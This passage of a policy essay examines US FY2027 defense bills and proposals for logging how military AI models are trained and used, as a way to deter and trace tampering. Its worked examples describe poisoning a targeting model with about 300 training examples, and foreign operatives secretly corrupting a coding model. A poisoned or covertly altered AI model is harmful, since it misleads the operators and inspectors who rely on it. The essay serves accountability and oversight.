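The bills for fiscal year 2027 focus more on records of use. The Senate committee's version would require autonomous weapons to record target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Arms Control Today reported. The version the House passed in July would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate never debated its own version because a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 (POGO, 2026).

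One of the two bills would abolish about 40 reporting requirements, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Some of those reports may deserve to go, since unread reports waste their writers' time. The Senate version also limits officials' travel money until the department delivers certain reports, and Congress could attach a similar penalty to a training log requirement.

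Two bills by individual senators go further. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require AI-assisted weapons to keep records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough to review an attack afterwards. It would also let cleared people within the department audit the technology. From those records, an inspector could see that the model had ranked the marked launcher last and that the officer had accepted the ranking. The inspector could not tell why unless each record also included the model's fingerprint, which could be looked up in the training log.

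The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate, comes closest to covering training. Companies that supply designated frontier models would have to report poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, saved weights, system prompts or safety filters within 72 hours of discovering it. The defence secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. The bill would also require logging and record retention before the defence department could deploy AI for lethal targeting and other high-risk uses.

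This would cover the engineer's 300 examples if the defence secretary had designated the contractor's model as a frontier model and somebody had discovered the tampering. It might not cover a change that a senior official ordered, because the contractor could call the change authorised. A rule requiring 30 days' notice to Congress of any change in whom a model obeys would cover that case.

Forethought proposes logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, which officials may not lawfully destroy at will. It notes that contracts often forbid AI companies to retain government data, so the government would have to keep the logs itself. Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. If each of 3 million users sent ten requests a day, no human staff could read the 30 million daily entries. The flagging rules would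 need a second approver, as would the rules for sorting changes.

A training log is far smaller. At ten minutes an entry, one person could read a year's 1,040 controlled changes in about 173 hours, or about a month of full-time work. GAO or a committee could assign someone to do this, provided that person understood training data.

### After something has gone wrong

Good records can help limit the damage from a corrupted model as well as identify who corrupted it. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives corrupt an American coding model, and its developer finds out nine months later. Because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, companies and the government have to rewrite years of software. A military with a complete training log could list every model trained on a bad batch of data, withdraw those models, and keep the rest in service. It would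 also need a record of which machines had run each version and when.

The log's deterrent effect is harder to estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that anyone notices the launchers' odd ranking. If investigators would then identify the engineer half the time without a log and nine times in ten with one, the log raises the chance of catching the engineer from 10 to 18 per cent. Most of the remaining chance of escape comes from nobody noticing the ranking, which a log alone does not change, though reading it regularly might.

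A superior could also use the log's record of refusals to find and punish the approvers who objected, and a foreign intelligence service would learn a great deal from the test results. To protect approvers, the contractor could identify them in the log by code and give the inspector general and GAO the list that matches codes to names. If only the inspector general had the list, the president could dismiss the inspector general and choose a successor, who would then have it.
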